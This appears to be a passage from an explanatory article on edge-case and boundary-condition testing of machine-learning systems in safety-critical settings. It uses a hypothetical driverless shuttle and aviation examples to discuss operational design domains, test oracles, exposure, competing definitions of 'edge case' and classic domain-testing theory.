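# Edge-case and boundary-condition testing of machine-learning systems in safety-critical settings

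## Valid inputs, operating domains and failures

Edge-case testing and boundary-condition testing look for mistakes in a machine-learning system before people's safety depends on it. An edge case is a rare or extreme input that can still turn up in normal use, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress across a road. A boundary condition is an input at a limit or just to either side of it, such as 60 or 61 km/h for a vehicle capped at 60 km/h. Both matter most in safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses that term for systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Its examples include flight controls, train brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

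Before running either kind of test, a tester has to know which inputs the system should handle and how to tell when it has handled one badly. A written specification covers most of this for ordinary software but less of it for machine learning.

In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital. Its specification permits speeds up to 60 km/h and light rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, covers such "hub-to-hub" vehicles, which run on a predefined route with fixed start and end points. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), limits cars that park themselves to 30 km/h.

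### Written code and learned behaviour

The shuttle's speed limiter is hand-written code. To implement the requirement "never exceed 60 km/h", a programmer writes a line that takes the lower of the requested speed and 60 km/h. A reviewer can trace that line directly to the requirement.

The pedestrian detector has no such line. Its developers collect camera images, and people draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. A training algorithm then runs the images through the model, measures how far the model's output is from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the gap, repeating this until the gap stops shrinking. The finished detector does contain code, but that code is mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers make it a pedestrian detector, and much the same code with different numbers could sort X-rays. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization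 for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) write that engineers used to specify and program the intended behaviour, whereas statistical learning algorithms infer it "from a body of data".

This disrupts a practice that safety engineering relies on. Aviation engineers break the requirements for a whole aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, until each requirement is small enough to check. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that this "flow-down" may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

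The National Academies treat the data as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Safety between the examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. If the shuttle's detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30, it should find the same pedestrian at 25, and it usually will. But a tester who has read the speed limiter's single comparison can be confident about every speed after trying a few, and has no similar reason to be confident about the detector. Existing methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so the National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing.

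### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work, written as parameters with permitted values. The idea came from the car industry. The European Commission's definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups, which are easy to apply to the shuttle.

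| Group | Examples from aviation | The invented shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental: conditions outside the product | Air temperature, wind, ice, dust; brightness and blur for cameras | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour; the station-to-hospital route |
| Operational: quantities belonging to the product itself | Altitude, airspeed, pitch and roll angles | Speed from 0 to 60 km/h |
| System health: the faults and wear it must tolerate | Sensor failure, a stuck actuator, gradual deterioration | All cameras working |

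People forget that a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) also covers system health. A shuttle driving on a dry road at 30 km/h with one failed camera is outside its ODD, even though the weather and speed are within limits.

The permitted region need not be a simple box either. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, so a manufacturer could allow 60 km/h on a dry road and only 45 in rain. (The invented shuttle keeps things simple and allows 60 in both.)

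Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, explain that the manufacturer chooses how to define the operational design domain (ODD) but must justify the choice to the approval authority. They list typical entries, such as maximum speed, road type, areas of operation and weather conditions like "no snow". A broader ODD gives the manufacturer more to demonstrate, because the authority conducts or witnesses only some of the tests and the manufacturer must still demonstrate safe control of the vehicle in any untested condition that could occur inside the ODD. Adding a new location requires amending the approval, possibly with more tests.

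An ODD for the whole vehicle is too coarse for the people training the model, so engineers pass it down layer by layer, a process they call allocation. In aviation, the domain at the top layer is called the operational domain, and "ODD" refers to those at the layers beneath. The lowest layer is the model. Another is the machine-learning constituent, which combines one or more models with the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

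Three things can happen to a parameter on the way down, as EASA sets out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024):

- It can turn into something the sensor registers. "Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour" means little to a model that receives only pixels, so the shuttle's engineers would add limits on brightness, contrast and blur, and trace them back to the rain limit where they can.
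- Its range can shrink, because the model performs well enough only in part of the original range.
- Now and then its range can grow. Engineers might train the detector on rain of 4 mm an hour so that it copes better at 2.5.

When the model's input range shrinks, the excluded inputs still occur. Another part of the constituent has to keep them from reaching the model, and another part of the vehicle has to handle the situation.

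The way to document these definitions is not fully settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format because, according to the paper, EASA's guidance leaves developers to work out the definitions themselves. EASA is also revising the guidance, and a third issue, released for comment in June 2026, extends its scope to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

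### Permitted, covered and encountered inputs

The inputs the specification permits, the inputs the training data covers, and the inputs the system receives in operation overlap heavily in a good design, but they are never identical. Treating them as one set causes much of the confusion about testing.

Kaakai and colleagues give a numerical example in which all three differ. A learned component that helps with take-off is specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and for speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the local speed of sound). The developers find too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. In service, heavy cargo aircraft take off faster than Mach 0.4, with some reaching Mach 0.5.

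A take-off from an airfield below sea level is now permitted but not covered. The developers are responsible for handling this case, and a test of it checks whether the rest of the component keeps the input away from the model. A cargo aircraft flying at Mach 0.45 is an input that is encountered but that the specification does not permit. Either someone used the product on the wrong aircraft or someone left out a requirement. The specification permits the combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, but it is never encountered because no runway is that high, so an assessor would learn very little about safety from testing it.

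Range checks miss the hardest case in the example. Suppose the developers gathered all their data in cool weather and never listed air temperature as a parameter. On a hot day, the altitude and Mach number are both within their permitted ranges, so a monitor checking only these values raises no alarm, even though the model's answer suits cool weather. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input a novelty. They concede that monitoring in operation may not catch it, because anyone who knew how to detect it would already have added the missing parameter.

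EASA's glossary defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, and out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than the training data. An input can easily be out-of-distribution without being an outlier. If the shuttle's developers recorded all their training images on dry days, a street in light rain is out-of-distribution but still inside the ODD. If the detector performs badly there, the manufacturer cannot blame the operator for driving in the rain.

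The shuttle cannot always recognise when it has left its ODD because, as the National Academies point out, a system often has to judge this through the same kind of error-prone learned sensing that it uses for everything else. A shuttle that estimates rainfall from its camera will sometimes mistake 4 mm an hour for 2, so some inputs that the specification forbids will still get through. New things also appear inside the domain. A kind of vehicle that did not exist when the developers gathered their data can pull out in front of the shuttle on a dry afternoon, at a legal 40 km/h.

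### Failure, oracle and exposure

Engineers traditionally link failure to something breaking. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. This definition fits a snapped cable, but it fits poorly when a detector misses a man in a dark coat at dusk even though its camera and computer are working properly. The Commission treats such cases separately as "operational safety", which covers missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse, all "without system faults".

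For learned components, it is simpler to use one wider definition. A failure is any response that violates a requirement applying to that input, whether or not any part of the system is faulty. This definition also covers inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD). In a cloudburst, the shuttle does not have to finish its trip, but it does have to stop safely, so it fails if it keeps driving.

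What counts as a failure also depends on whether the component or the whole system is being assessed. A detector that processes twenty images a second may miss a pedestrian in one image and find her in the next. The detector has then failed once, but the shuttle has not failed if it still brakes in good time. Failure rates per image and per encounter can differ enormously, so a rate reported without its unit is close to useless.

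To count failures, testers need an oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether a response was correct. (EASA's glossary uses the word differently, for an attack in which someone probes a model with crafted inputs.) For the speed limiter, the oracle simply checks whether the speed is above 60. There is no such formula for the detector, and the National Academies ask how one would even specify that an image contains a car. In practice, the oracle is a person who drew boxes around objects, and people leave boxes out, draw them in the wrong place and pick the wrong label.

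Labelling errors are a serious problem when model failures are rare. Suppose a detector is wrong once in 10,000 cases and the human labels are wrong once in 1,000. In a million cases, the tester will see roughly 1,100 disagreements between model and label, and about 1,000 of them will be labelling mistakes.

For a whole vehicle, the oracle is a set of pass and fail criteria. The EU rules that Ciuffo and colleagues interpret base these criteria on the performance requirements, so that they apply to every safety-relevant combination of conditions, including untested ones. For self-parking cars, the European Commission leaves the criteria to the approval authority.

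Exposure is how often a situation arises, per hour, per mile or per request. It matters because risk, as the National Academies define it, depends on how often harm occurs as well as on how bad it is. Suppose the shuttle meets a flooded dip once in 1,000 hours and mishandles half of them, which gives one failure in 2,000 hours. Suppose it also meets 20 crossing pedestrians an hour and mishandles one in 10,000, which gives one failure in 500 hours. The detector is far less likely to fail on a given pedestrian than on a given flood, but pedestrians still account for four times as many failures. How low such rates must be depends on the harm each failure can do and on what society will tolerate.

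### Why average accuracy misleads

If the shuttle's detector gets 99.99% of a million test cases right, it gets 100 wrong, and the average accuracy doesn't identify which ones.

A pedestrian detector that is 99.99% accurate on a million test cases makes 100 errors. These might be spread evenly, so that every kind of pedestrian is equally likely to be missed, or concentrated in one group. For example, if 200 of the cases show wheelchair users in the rain, and the detector misses half of those and gets everything else right, its overall accuracy is still 99.99%, but its accuracy for wheelchair users in the rain is 50%.

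Such clustering is to be expected. Models are trained to minimize overall error, and the National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to do this by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. This tradeoff causes problems when the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

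The shuttle's route ends at a hospital. If wheelchair users in the rain are ten times as common there as in the test data, they make up 2,000 cases in a million, and the same detector misses 1,000 of them. Overall accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, a change few people would notice on a dashboard. A tester who had broken the results down by situation would have found 100 misses in 200 cases before the shuttle carried any passengers, if someone had labeled the wheelchairs in the data.

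## Telling an edge case from a boundary condition

Breaking test results down by situation requires sorting the situations into groups, and engineers disagree about which ones count as "edge cases". *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) reports on a European meeting of 70 to 80 people working on automated driving, where one discussion group concluded that the definitions were diverse and imprecise. A speaker there asked how testing the edge of an operational design domain (ODD) relates to testing edge cases. These are different tasks, although at least one published definition treats them as the same.

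### Five definitions and two inputs

Two inputs to the hypothetical shuttle illustrate the disagreement. In the first, the shuttle drives at exactly 60 km/h, its highest permitted speed, in rain of 1 mm an hour, as it does on most wet days. In the second, it drives at 30 km/h past a student with a large stop sign printed on his T-shirt.

Kaakai and colleagues, writing for aviation, define an edge case as an input on the boundary of an ODD, with exactly one parameter at the maximum or minimum of its valid range. The definition doesn't depend on how often the input occurs. In their take-off example, the speed range starts at Mach 0, as does every take-off, so an aircraft waiting on the runway is already on the edge.

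*Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible" value of a single parameter. BSI's first definition, from January 2020, covered any scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the system, but BSI narrowed it five months later. A specification from the standards bodies DIN and SAE, which Kalisvaart and colleagues quote, resembles BSI's first definition. It covers scenarios in which extreme parameter values, or the mere presence of a parameter, challenge the system's capabilities.

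The European Commission's regulation doesn't define "edge case" separately. It mentions edge cases in its definition of "critical scenarios" and gives "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" as an example. The Commission kept this wording when it amended the regulation in 2026. The regulation sets separate requirements for driving at ODD boundaries, so the Commission evidently distinguishes edge cases from boundary conditions.

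*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the system can handle it safely. This excludes rare situations that the vehicle handles safely without such attention and those that engineers have already addressed.

Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, has since dropped rarity from the definition. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, including common objects. He writes on a conference slide that what people think is rare or extreme is irrelevant (Koopman, 2026).

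| Source | What makes an input an edge case | 60 km/h in light rain | Stop sign on a T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaakai and colleagues | One parameter at the end of its valid range | Yes | No |
| BSI | One rare but plausible parameter value | No | Yes |
| European Commission | Unexpected and exceptionally improbable | No | Probably |
| Koopman, Kane and Black | Rare, and needs its own design work | No | Only if the shuttle can't already handle it |
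| Koopman | Thin or missing in the training data | Only if the training drives were slower or drier | If the data has few such shirts |

A supplier who promises to "test all edge cases" could therefore keep that promise by running only the 60 km/h test or only the T-shirt test.

### The aviation wording and the draft standard

The aviation definitions are inconsistent, which matters to anyone who copies them into a test plan. Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case as a point where "at least one" parameter is at an extreme. An edge case has exactly one parameter at an extreme, so by this wording every edge case is also a corner case. But Kaakai and colleagues also state that their categories are disjoint for any given component.

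"At least one" is almost certainly a slip for "at least two". Every corner case they name has both altitude and Mach number at an end of a range, they place permitted corner cases at the vertices of the domain, and they later describe infeasible corner cases as having "two or more" parameters at their extremes. Even with this correction, corner cases and outliers overlap, because infeasible corner cases, such as a take-off from 15,000 feet, also count as outliers. The overlap does little harm if a test database stores infeasible corner cases as a subtype of outlier.

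The definitions also leave some boundary points unclassified. Their take-off domain is an irregular pentagon, in effect a rectangle with the infeasible corner cut off, so one side slopes. Points on the sloping side are not edge cases or corner cases, because neither altitude nor speed is at the end of its overall range. They are not nominal either, because nominal data lies in the interior. Road vehicles have the same problem whenever one limit depends on another. If the top speed drops to 45 km/h in rain, then 46 km/h in rain is just over the limit, even though it is otherwise an ordinary speed.

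Kaakai and colleagues expected their terms to serve as reference terms in a joint aviation standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard is still a draft, so the definitions could still change. SAE International and EUROCAE (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026 on its working-group page (*WG-114*), which lists Kaakai as one of the two chairs.

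As of the 2025 draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so developers couldn't use it for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

### Two separate questions

Most of the conflict goes away once a tester records both how close an input is to a limit and how rare it is in operation. An input close to a limit is a boundary condition, and a rare input is an edge case, which the design and training data probably cover thinly or not at all. The shuttle's top speed is a limit, but the shuttle reaches it often and the training data should include many examples of it, so it is a boundary condition and not an edge case.

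An input can be both an edge case and a boundary condition, and many inputs are neither. A corner case combines two or more parameter values that are each extreme or unusual, and either label can apply to it. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions on its own, but the combination may be rare.

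The summary of *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, listed in a French transport ministry catalogue, notes that people also use "edge" for extremely severe scenarios. This adds to the confusion, because a child running into the road outside a school is an extremely severe scenario but may be neither rare nor near any limit. Severity is better left out of the label and used to decide which tests to run first.

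### Which limit

"Close to a limit" means little until the tester has said which limit, because a learned system has at least three kinds.

A declared limit is the end of a permitted range in the ODD. The manufacturer sets it, and anyone can look it up. The European Commission requires a vehicle that reaches its ODD boundary to perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. Inputs on both sides of the limit are therefore worth testing. The shuttle should carry on at 2.4 mm of rain an hour and be stopping at 2.6 mm. A proposed explanation of a draft UN regulation, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle rules, similarly includes confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

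The width of the boundary around a limit depends on measurement accuracy. If the shuttle's limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour and its estimate is usually accurate to within 0.5 mm, it could misjudge which side of the limit any rate from 2.0 to 3.0 mm falls on, so a tester should treat that whole range as the boundary.

A required-performance limit separates situations a system must handle successfully from those in which it need only reduce the harm. The European Commission requires fully automated vehicles to avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions and to minimise the risk to people. Stopping distance is one plausible place to draw the line. Suppose the shuttle reacts in half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h it covers about 8 metres before braking and 28 while braking, or 36 in all. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, it should stop in time. If she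 steps out 20 metres ahead, it can't, but it must still brake, which cuts the speed at impact to about 46 km/h.

This line can move while the ODD stays the same. For cars that park themselves, the 2026 amendment requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in its path, cutting in or crossing. Softening the impact is no longer enough for any of these collisions, so the manufacturer has to keep the speed low enough for the car to stop every time.

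A behaviour boundary is the set of inputs at which a trained model's output or outcome changes, regardless of where the specification puts its limits. A programmer chose 60 km/h as the point where the hand-written speed limiter changes its behaviour, but nobody chose where the pedestrian detector's output changes. The detector might stop detecting a man in a dark coat once the rain exceeds 1.8 mm an hour, well inside the ODD. Koopman gives a similar example of a model trained on dry roads and wet roads but not damp ones. It may treat a damp road as entirely dry or entirely wet, and it switches somewhere in between. Testers need separate methods to find such points, so a first classification can only use written limits.

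### How rare is rare

Koopman, Kane and Black concede that "rare" is relative, and they tie it to whether a situation will arise often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. A shuttle running 12 hours a day drives 4,380 hours a year, so it would encounter an event that occurs once in 100,000 hours about every 23 years. A fleet of 500 such shuttles would encounter one about every 17 days.

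The amount of recorded data is a more useful basis for setting a threshold. Suppose the shuttle's developers recorded 10,000 hours of driving. A situation that arises once in 1,000 hours should appear only about ten times, and one that arises once in 100,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Koopman compares this to learning the payoffs of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so there is less than one chance in 290 that the tickets include a grand-prize winner. For the shuttle, "less than once in 1,000 hours" is a defensible cut-off, though someone with ten times the data could reasonably choose a lower one.

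The French transport directorate DGITM, in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), describes edge cases as extremely rare cases that can't always be assigned a probability. It wants testers to look for them anyway, because a system has no protection against a severe case that its designer left out. Testers should therefore treat a case of unknown frequency as rare until they have evidence that it isn't.

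With a threshold chosen, the two questions give four cells. "Limit" here means a declared or required-performance limit.

| | Common in operation | Rare in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Near a limit | Boundary condition: 60 km/h on the straight road to the hospital | Both: a mattress falls off a van 36 metres ahead of the shuttle at 60 km/h |
| Far from any limit | Neither: a pedestrian on a marked crossing on a dry afternoon, with the shuttle at 30 km/h | Edge case: a student in a stop-sign T-shirt, in the same conditions |

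Situations in the "neither" cell still need tests because they make up most of the shuttle's daily operation. In the earlier example, ordinary pedestrian crossings accounted for four times as many failures as flooded dips.

### Sorting inputs in order

The order of the steps matters because each limit applies to a particular component, and because there is no point in estimating how often an impossible input occurs.

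1. Name the component under test and write down its limits.
2. Ask whether the input can occur in service. If it can't, drop it and record why. An input outside the ODD that can still occur stays in.
3. Compare the input with the declared and required-performance limits. If it is at one of them or just to either side, call it a boundary condition and note which limit.
4. Estimate its exposure. If it is rarer than the threshold, or if nobody can estimate it, call it an edge case.
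5. If two or more parameter values are extreme or unusual, add "corner case".
6. Count similar examples in the training data. If the input is common in service but scarce in the data, record a coverage gap.

Dropping inputs from the tests is the riskiest step. Koopman, Kane and Black warn about combinations that designers thought impossible, such as an icy road in a tropical climate. A summer hailstorm can ice over such a road in a few minutes.

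The table applies the steps to eight inputs for the whole shuttle, with invented frequencies.

| Input | Exposure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing, 30 km/h, dry | 20 an hour | Neither |
| 60 km/h on a dry, straight road | Every trip | Boundary condition (declared limit) |
| Rain of 2.6 mm an hour, 30 km/h | Once in 50 hours | Boundary condition (declared limit, just outside) |
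| 60 km/h in rain of 2.5 mm an hour | Once in 200 hours | Boundary condition (two declared limits) and corner case |
| Student in a stop-sign T-shirt, 30 km/h, dry | Once in 20,000 hours | Edge case |
| Mattress falls off a van 36 metres ahead at 60 km/h | Once in 100,000 hours | Boundary condition (declared and required-performance limits), edge case and corner case |
| Road worker in a high-visibility vest, 30 km/h, dry; the training drives avoided roadworks | 5 an hour, all year | Neither, but a coverage gap |
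| Pedestrian running at 60 km/h, generated by a simulator | Never | Dropped |

A dry road is at the bottom of the permitted rainfall range, but it doesn't count as extreme because rainfall can't be negative, so there is nothing below that limit to test. Without this exception, driving at 60 km/h on a sunny day would be a corner case.

These labels differ most from Koopman's on the road worker, whom Koopman would call an edge case. Koopman's team found a failure of this type in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing and had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones. A separate label is useful because the remedy is different. At five road workers an hour, developers can film hundreds in a month, without having to imagine one or wait years for one to appear. That frequency also makes the gap more urgent than most edge cases.

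Labels based on operation also still apply after developers fix a model. Suppose the developers hire actors, film 5,000 stop-sign T-shirts and retrain the detector until it handles them correctly. Under the 2019 definition, the T-shirt is no longer an edge case, so a team would remove it from its list of open edge cases. But the shirts are as rare on the street as before, and later training could undo the fix without anyone noticing in traffic. The T-shirt should stay on the list, with a note that the data now covers it, so that testers check it on every new version.

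### The label depends on the component

The take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues shows why the procedure starts by naming a component. The machine-learning constituent has to handle altitudes down to −1,300 feet, but the model inside it only has to handle altitudes down to zero. Kaakai and colleagues classify some points as follows, using "edge case" to mean a point on the boundary.

| Point | For the model | For the constituent |
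|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Outlier | Corner case |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 feet | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

An aircraft passing Mach 0.1 on a sea-level runway is at the lowest altitude the model accepts, and it is well inside the constituent's range. By the two-question test it is a boundary condition for the model and not for the constituent. It isn't an edge case for either, because many busy airports are close to sea level. (Amsterdam's is about 11 feet below it.)

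At sea level, the constituent has to stop using the model and do something else. Nothing in the constituent's specification changes there, so someone who tests only against that document has no reason to check that altitude. If the altitude reading wavers by a few feet, the constituent could switch back and forth during a single take-off. Its tester therefore needs a list of the limits inside the constituent as well as the constituent's own limits.

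The same thing happens with sensors. Kalisvaart and colleagues note that an edge case for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not be one for radar. Thick fog, for example, scatters laser light far more than radio waves. The fog is equally frequent for both sensors, but it brings lidar closer to the point where detection fails. In the terms used here, the sensors therefore differ in their behaviour boundaries and not in how rare the fog is.

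Rarity also varies, but with place and season. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a change of location can bring a different set of edge cases. A kangaroo on the road is an edge case in Hamburg but common in parts of Queensland, so a manufacturer that adds a new route has to redo the exposure estimates even if the vehicle's software stays the same.

### Whether every mistake is an edge case

Koopman's 2026 essay defines edge cases by a system's mistakes as well as its training data. If an automated vehicle with no equipment defect makes a mistake, Koopman writes, it has "by definition encountered an edge case", meaning something it was under-trained on.

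Companies sometimes dismiss an embarrassing incident as a rare edge case, and Koopman rightly wants to take that excuse away. In his view, if the system got the scene wrong, its training was inadequate, however unusual the scene looked to the company.

Testers need a definition of "edge case" that they can apply before a failure. "Under-represented in the training data" works because anyone with access to the data can count how often a condition appears. For example, developers who recorded only in summer can predict trouble with heavy parkas before the first cold day. Testers can't use "whatever the vehicle gets wrong" this way, since nobody can list those inputs in advance.

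The claim is also impossible to refute. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect a cyclist, and the developers find 50,000 similar cyclists in the training data. A defender of the claim can always answer that 50,000 was too few. "Under-trained" then means only that the system made a mistake, so the definition is circular.

It also looks false as a claim about how much data there was. Kaakai and colleagues say that ordinary training data can cause a model to underperform on "particular known inputs". A model can be trained on an example many times and still get it wrong, for instance because people mislabelled it. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that systems trained end to end, from sensor input to driving, are hard to correct once they have learned the wrong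 behaviour. If so, a shortage of examples isn't the whole explanation.

A case on Koopman's conference slides is harder still to classify. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a robotaxi came up to a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing. A remote assistant in Michigan, asked whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered no, and the robotaxi drove past. More pictures of buses in the training set wouldn't have corrected the assistant's mistake, though the car may well have needed more training to recognise the bus without help.

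Koopman expects objections and replies in a footnote that they concern whether the training can be improved. This reply is strongest if "under-trained" is read more broadly, to mean that the training as a whole, including its labels and methods, failed to produce the right behaviour. That reading is consistent and worth keeping as a rule about responsibility, under which the developer answers for the mistake however rare the situation was, but it doesn't help anyone choose tests.

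The claim is more useful as a first guess after a failure. Investigators can count the similar examples in the training data and, if there are few, add more and see whether the errors stop. If there are already plenty, or if the errors continue, they should look at the labels, the training method and the people giving remote help. A stopped bus near a school on a weekday morning is neither rare nor close to any limit, so it counts as an ordinary input under the procedure above. Failing on it indicates a more serious problem with a robotaxi than failing on a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and calling both edge cases hides that difference.

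## The flaws each kind of test reveals

Boundary conditions and edge cases need separate tests because they usually reveal different flaws. Flaws near boundaries are better understood because software testers had worked out a theory of them by 1980. They developed it for hand-written code, and only part of it applies to trained models.

### Border errors in hand-written code

A program's "if" statements divide its possible inputs into regions, which *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) calls domains. All the inputs in one domain follow the same path through the code. A domain error occurs when an input follows the wrong path. Suppose the shuttle should drive when rain is at most 2.5 mm an hour and stop otherwise, but a programmer typed 2.6. When rain is 2.55 mm an hour, the program then follows the "drive" path instead of the "stop" path.

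In a paper in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983), White, Cohen and Steven Zeil explain how to choose the tests. An ON point lies exactly on the border, and an OFF point lies a small distance ε from it, on the side that doesn't include the border. For the rain limit, 2.50 mm is an ON point and 2.51 mm is an OFF point. If the shuttle drives at 2.50 mm and stops at 2.51 mm, any error in the border is smaller than 0.01 mm. With the mistyped limit of 2.6 mm, the shuttle drives at 2.51 mm and fails the test.

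When a limit depends on two parameters, such as a top speed that falls steadily as rain increases, the border is a line. The tester needs two ON points, with an OFF point between them, because a border with the wrong slope could pass a test at one spot and be wrong further along. Each extra parameter adds another ON point. Under six assumptions, P × (N + 3) tests per domain are enough to detect every border error larger than ε, where N is the number of inputs and P is the number of conditions along the path. A path with four conditions and three inputs needs at most 24 tests.

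Tests placed away from a border are worse at catching small shifts in it. Zhao, Lyu and Min show in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis* that partition testing, which divides the inputs into groups and samples each group, is relatively ineffective at catching such shifts.

### Which assumptions fail for a trained model

The method starts with a tester reading the program's code to find its borders. The pedestrian detector does much the same multiplication and addition on every image, so a tester can't find useful borders by reading its code. Most of the six assumptions also fail.

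| Assumption | Does it hold for the pedestrian detector? |
|---|---|
| A wrong path never happens to give the right output | No. With only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" to choose from, a detector using the wrong cue is often right |
| The program isn't missing a condition | No. Nobody wrote a list of conditions to check |
| Each border comes from one simple comparison | No. Millions of learned numbers shape it together |
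| Neighbouring domains compute different functions | Yes at a behaviour boundary, where the output changes by definition |
| The border is straight, and so is the correct one | No. No straight line separates images of people from other images |
| Inputs vary continuously | Nearly. Pixel brightness moves in small steps |

The number of inputs is another obstacle. A colour image with a million pixels contains three million values, so checking even one straight piece of border would take more than three million tests. The method also assumes an oracle who can decide "unequivocally" whether each output is correct, but human labellers make mistakes.

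The theory still applies in full to the ordinary code around the model, including the code that checks whether the shuttle is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The specification lists the ODD's limits, which are simple comparisons in a few parameters. Testing near borders is still good advice for the model itself, but the theory's guarantee no longer holds. If the detector works at 59 km/h and at 60 km/h, a tester has decent evidence, but no proof, that it works at 59.5 km/h.

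### What boundary tests find

The mistyped rain limit is a misplaced threshold, the simplest flaw that boundary tests expose. The robotaxi company Waymo reported a similar, real defect to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On higher-speed roads, its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Repeating the same flood on faster and faster roads could have revealed the problem. More floods on slow streets wouldn't have, because the cars were already detecting the water.

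Boundary tests also expose ambiguous requirements, often before anyone runs the tests. Suppose a shuttle's limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour. A tester setting up sprinklers to produce that much rain has to ask what period the limit is measured over. A 15-minute shower at 10 mm an hour, followed by 45 dry minutes, averages 2.5 mm over the hour. The shuttle may drive through the shower if the limit applies to the hourly average, but if it applies to the rate at any moment, the shower is at four times the limit.

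Pre-processing, the code that prepares inputs for the model, is another common source of flaws. Suppose the developers first built the shuttle for speeds up to 50 km/h, and a leftover line of code still replaces any higher speed with 50. At 60 km/h, the braking model calculates a stopping distance of about 26 metres when the shuttle needs 36. No test below 50 km/h can reveal this. Unit conversions can cause smaller errors. If a rain sensor works in inches and an engineer rounds the limit to 0.1 inch, the shuttle will keep driving in rain up to 2.54 mm.

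Training data tends to thin out towards the end of a range, and the model has to extrapolate beyond the last example. If the fastest training drive reached 57 km/h, the smoothness assumption doesn't help at 60, because the model has no faster example to interpolate towards.

Unstable switching, as in the take-off component at sea level, appears only when an input stays near a limit for a while. A shuttle with a single rain threshold of 2.5 mm could stop and restart every few seconds in moving traffic. A tester who tries 2.4 mm once and 2.6 mm once will see two correct responses and miss the problem. Engineers usually prevent it with two thresholds, so that the shuttle stops above 2.5 mm and resumes only below, say, 2.0 mm.

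### What edge-case tests find

The 1980s theory already included the missing path error, in which a program lacks a condition it should contain. Boundary tests can't reach this flaw because the code has no border to test where the condition should be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that no strategy based on the program's paths can find such errors systematically, especially when the missing condition concerns one exact value.

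The equivalent in a trained model is a missing concept. The National Academies explain that models often fail to detect that an input is new because deep learning systems are "lazy" and learn to represent only the features their training task requires. If every pedestrian in the training images was upright, training did not require the detector to represent posture. It might then represent a person lying in the road much as it represents a bin bag, and treat her as a familiar object.

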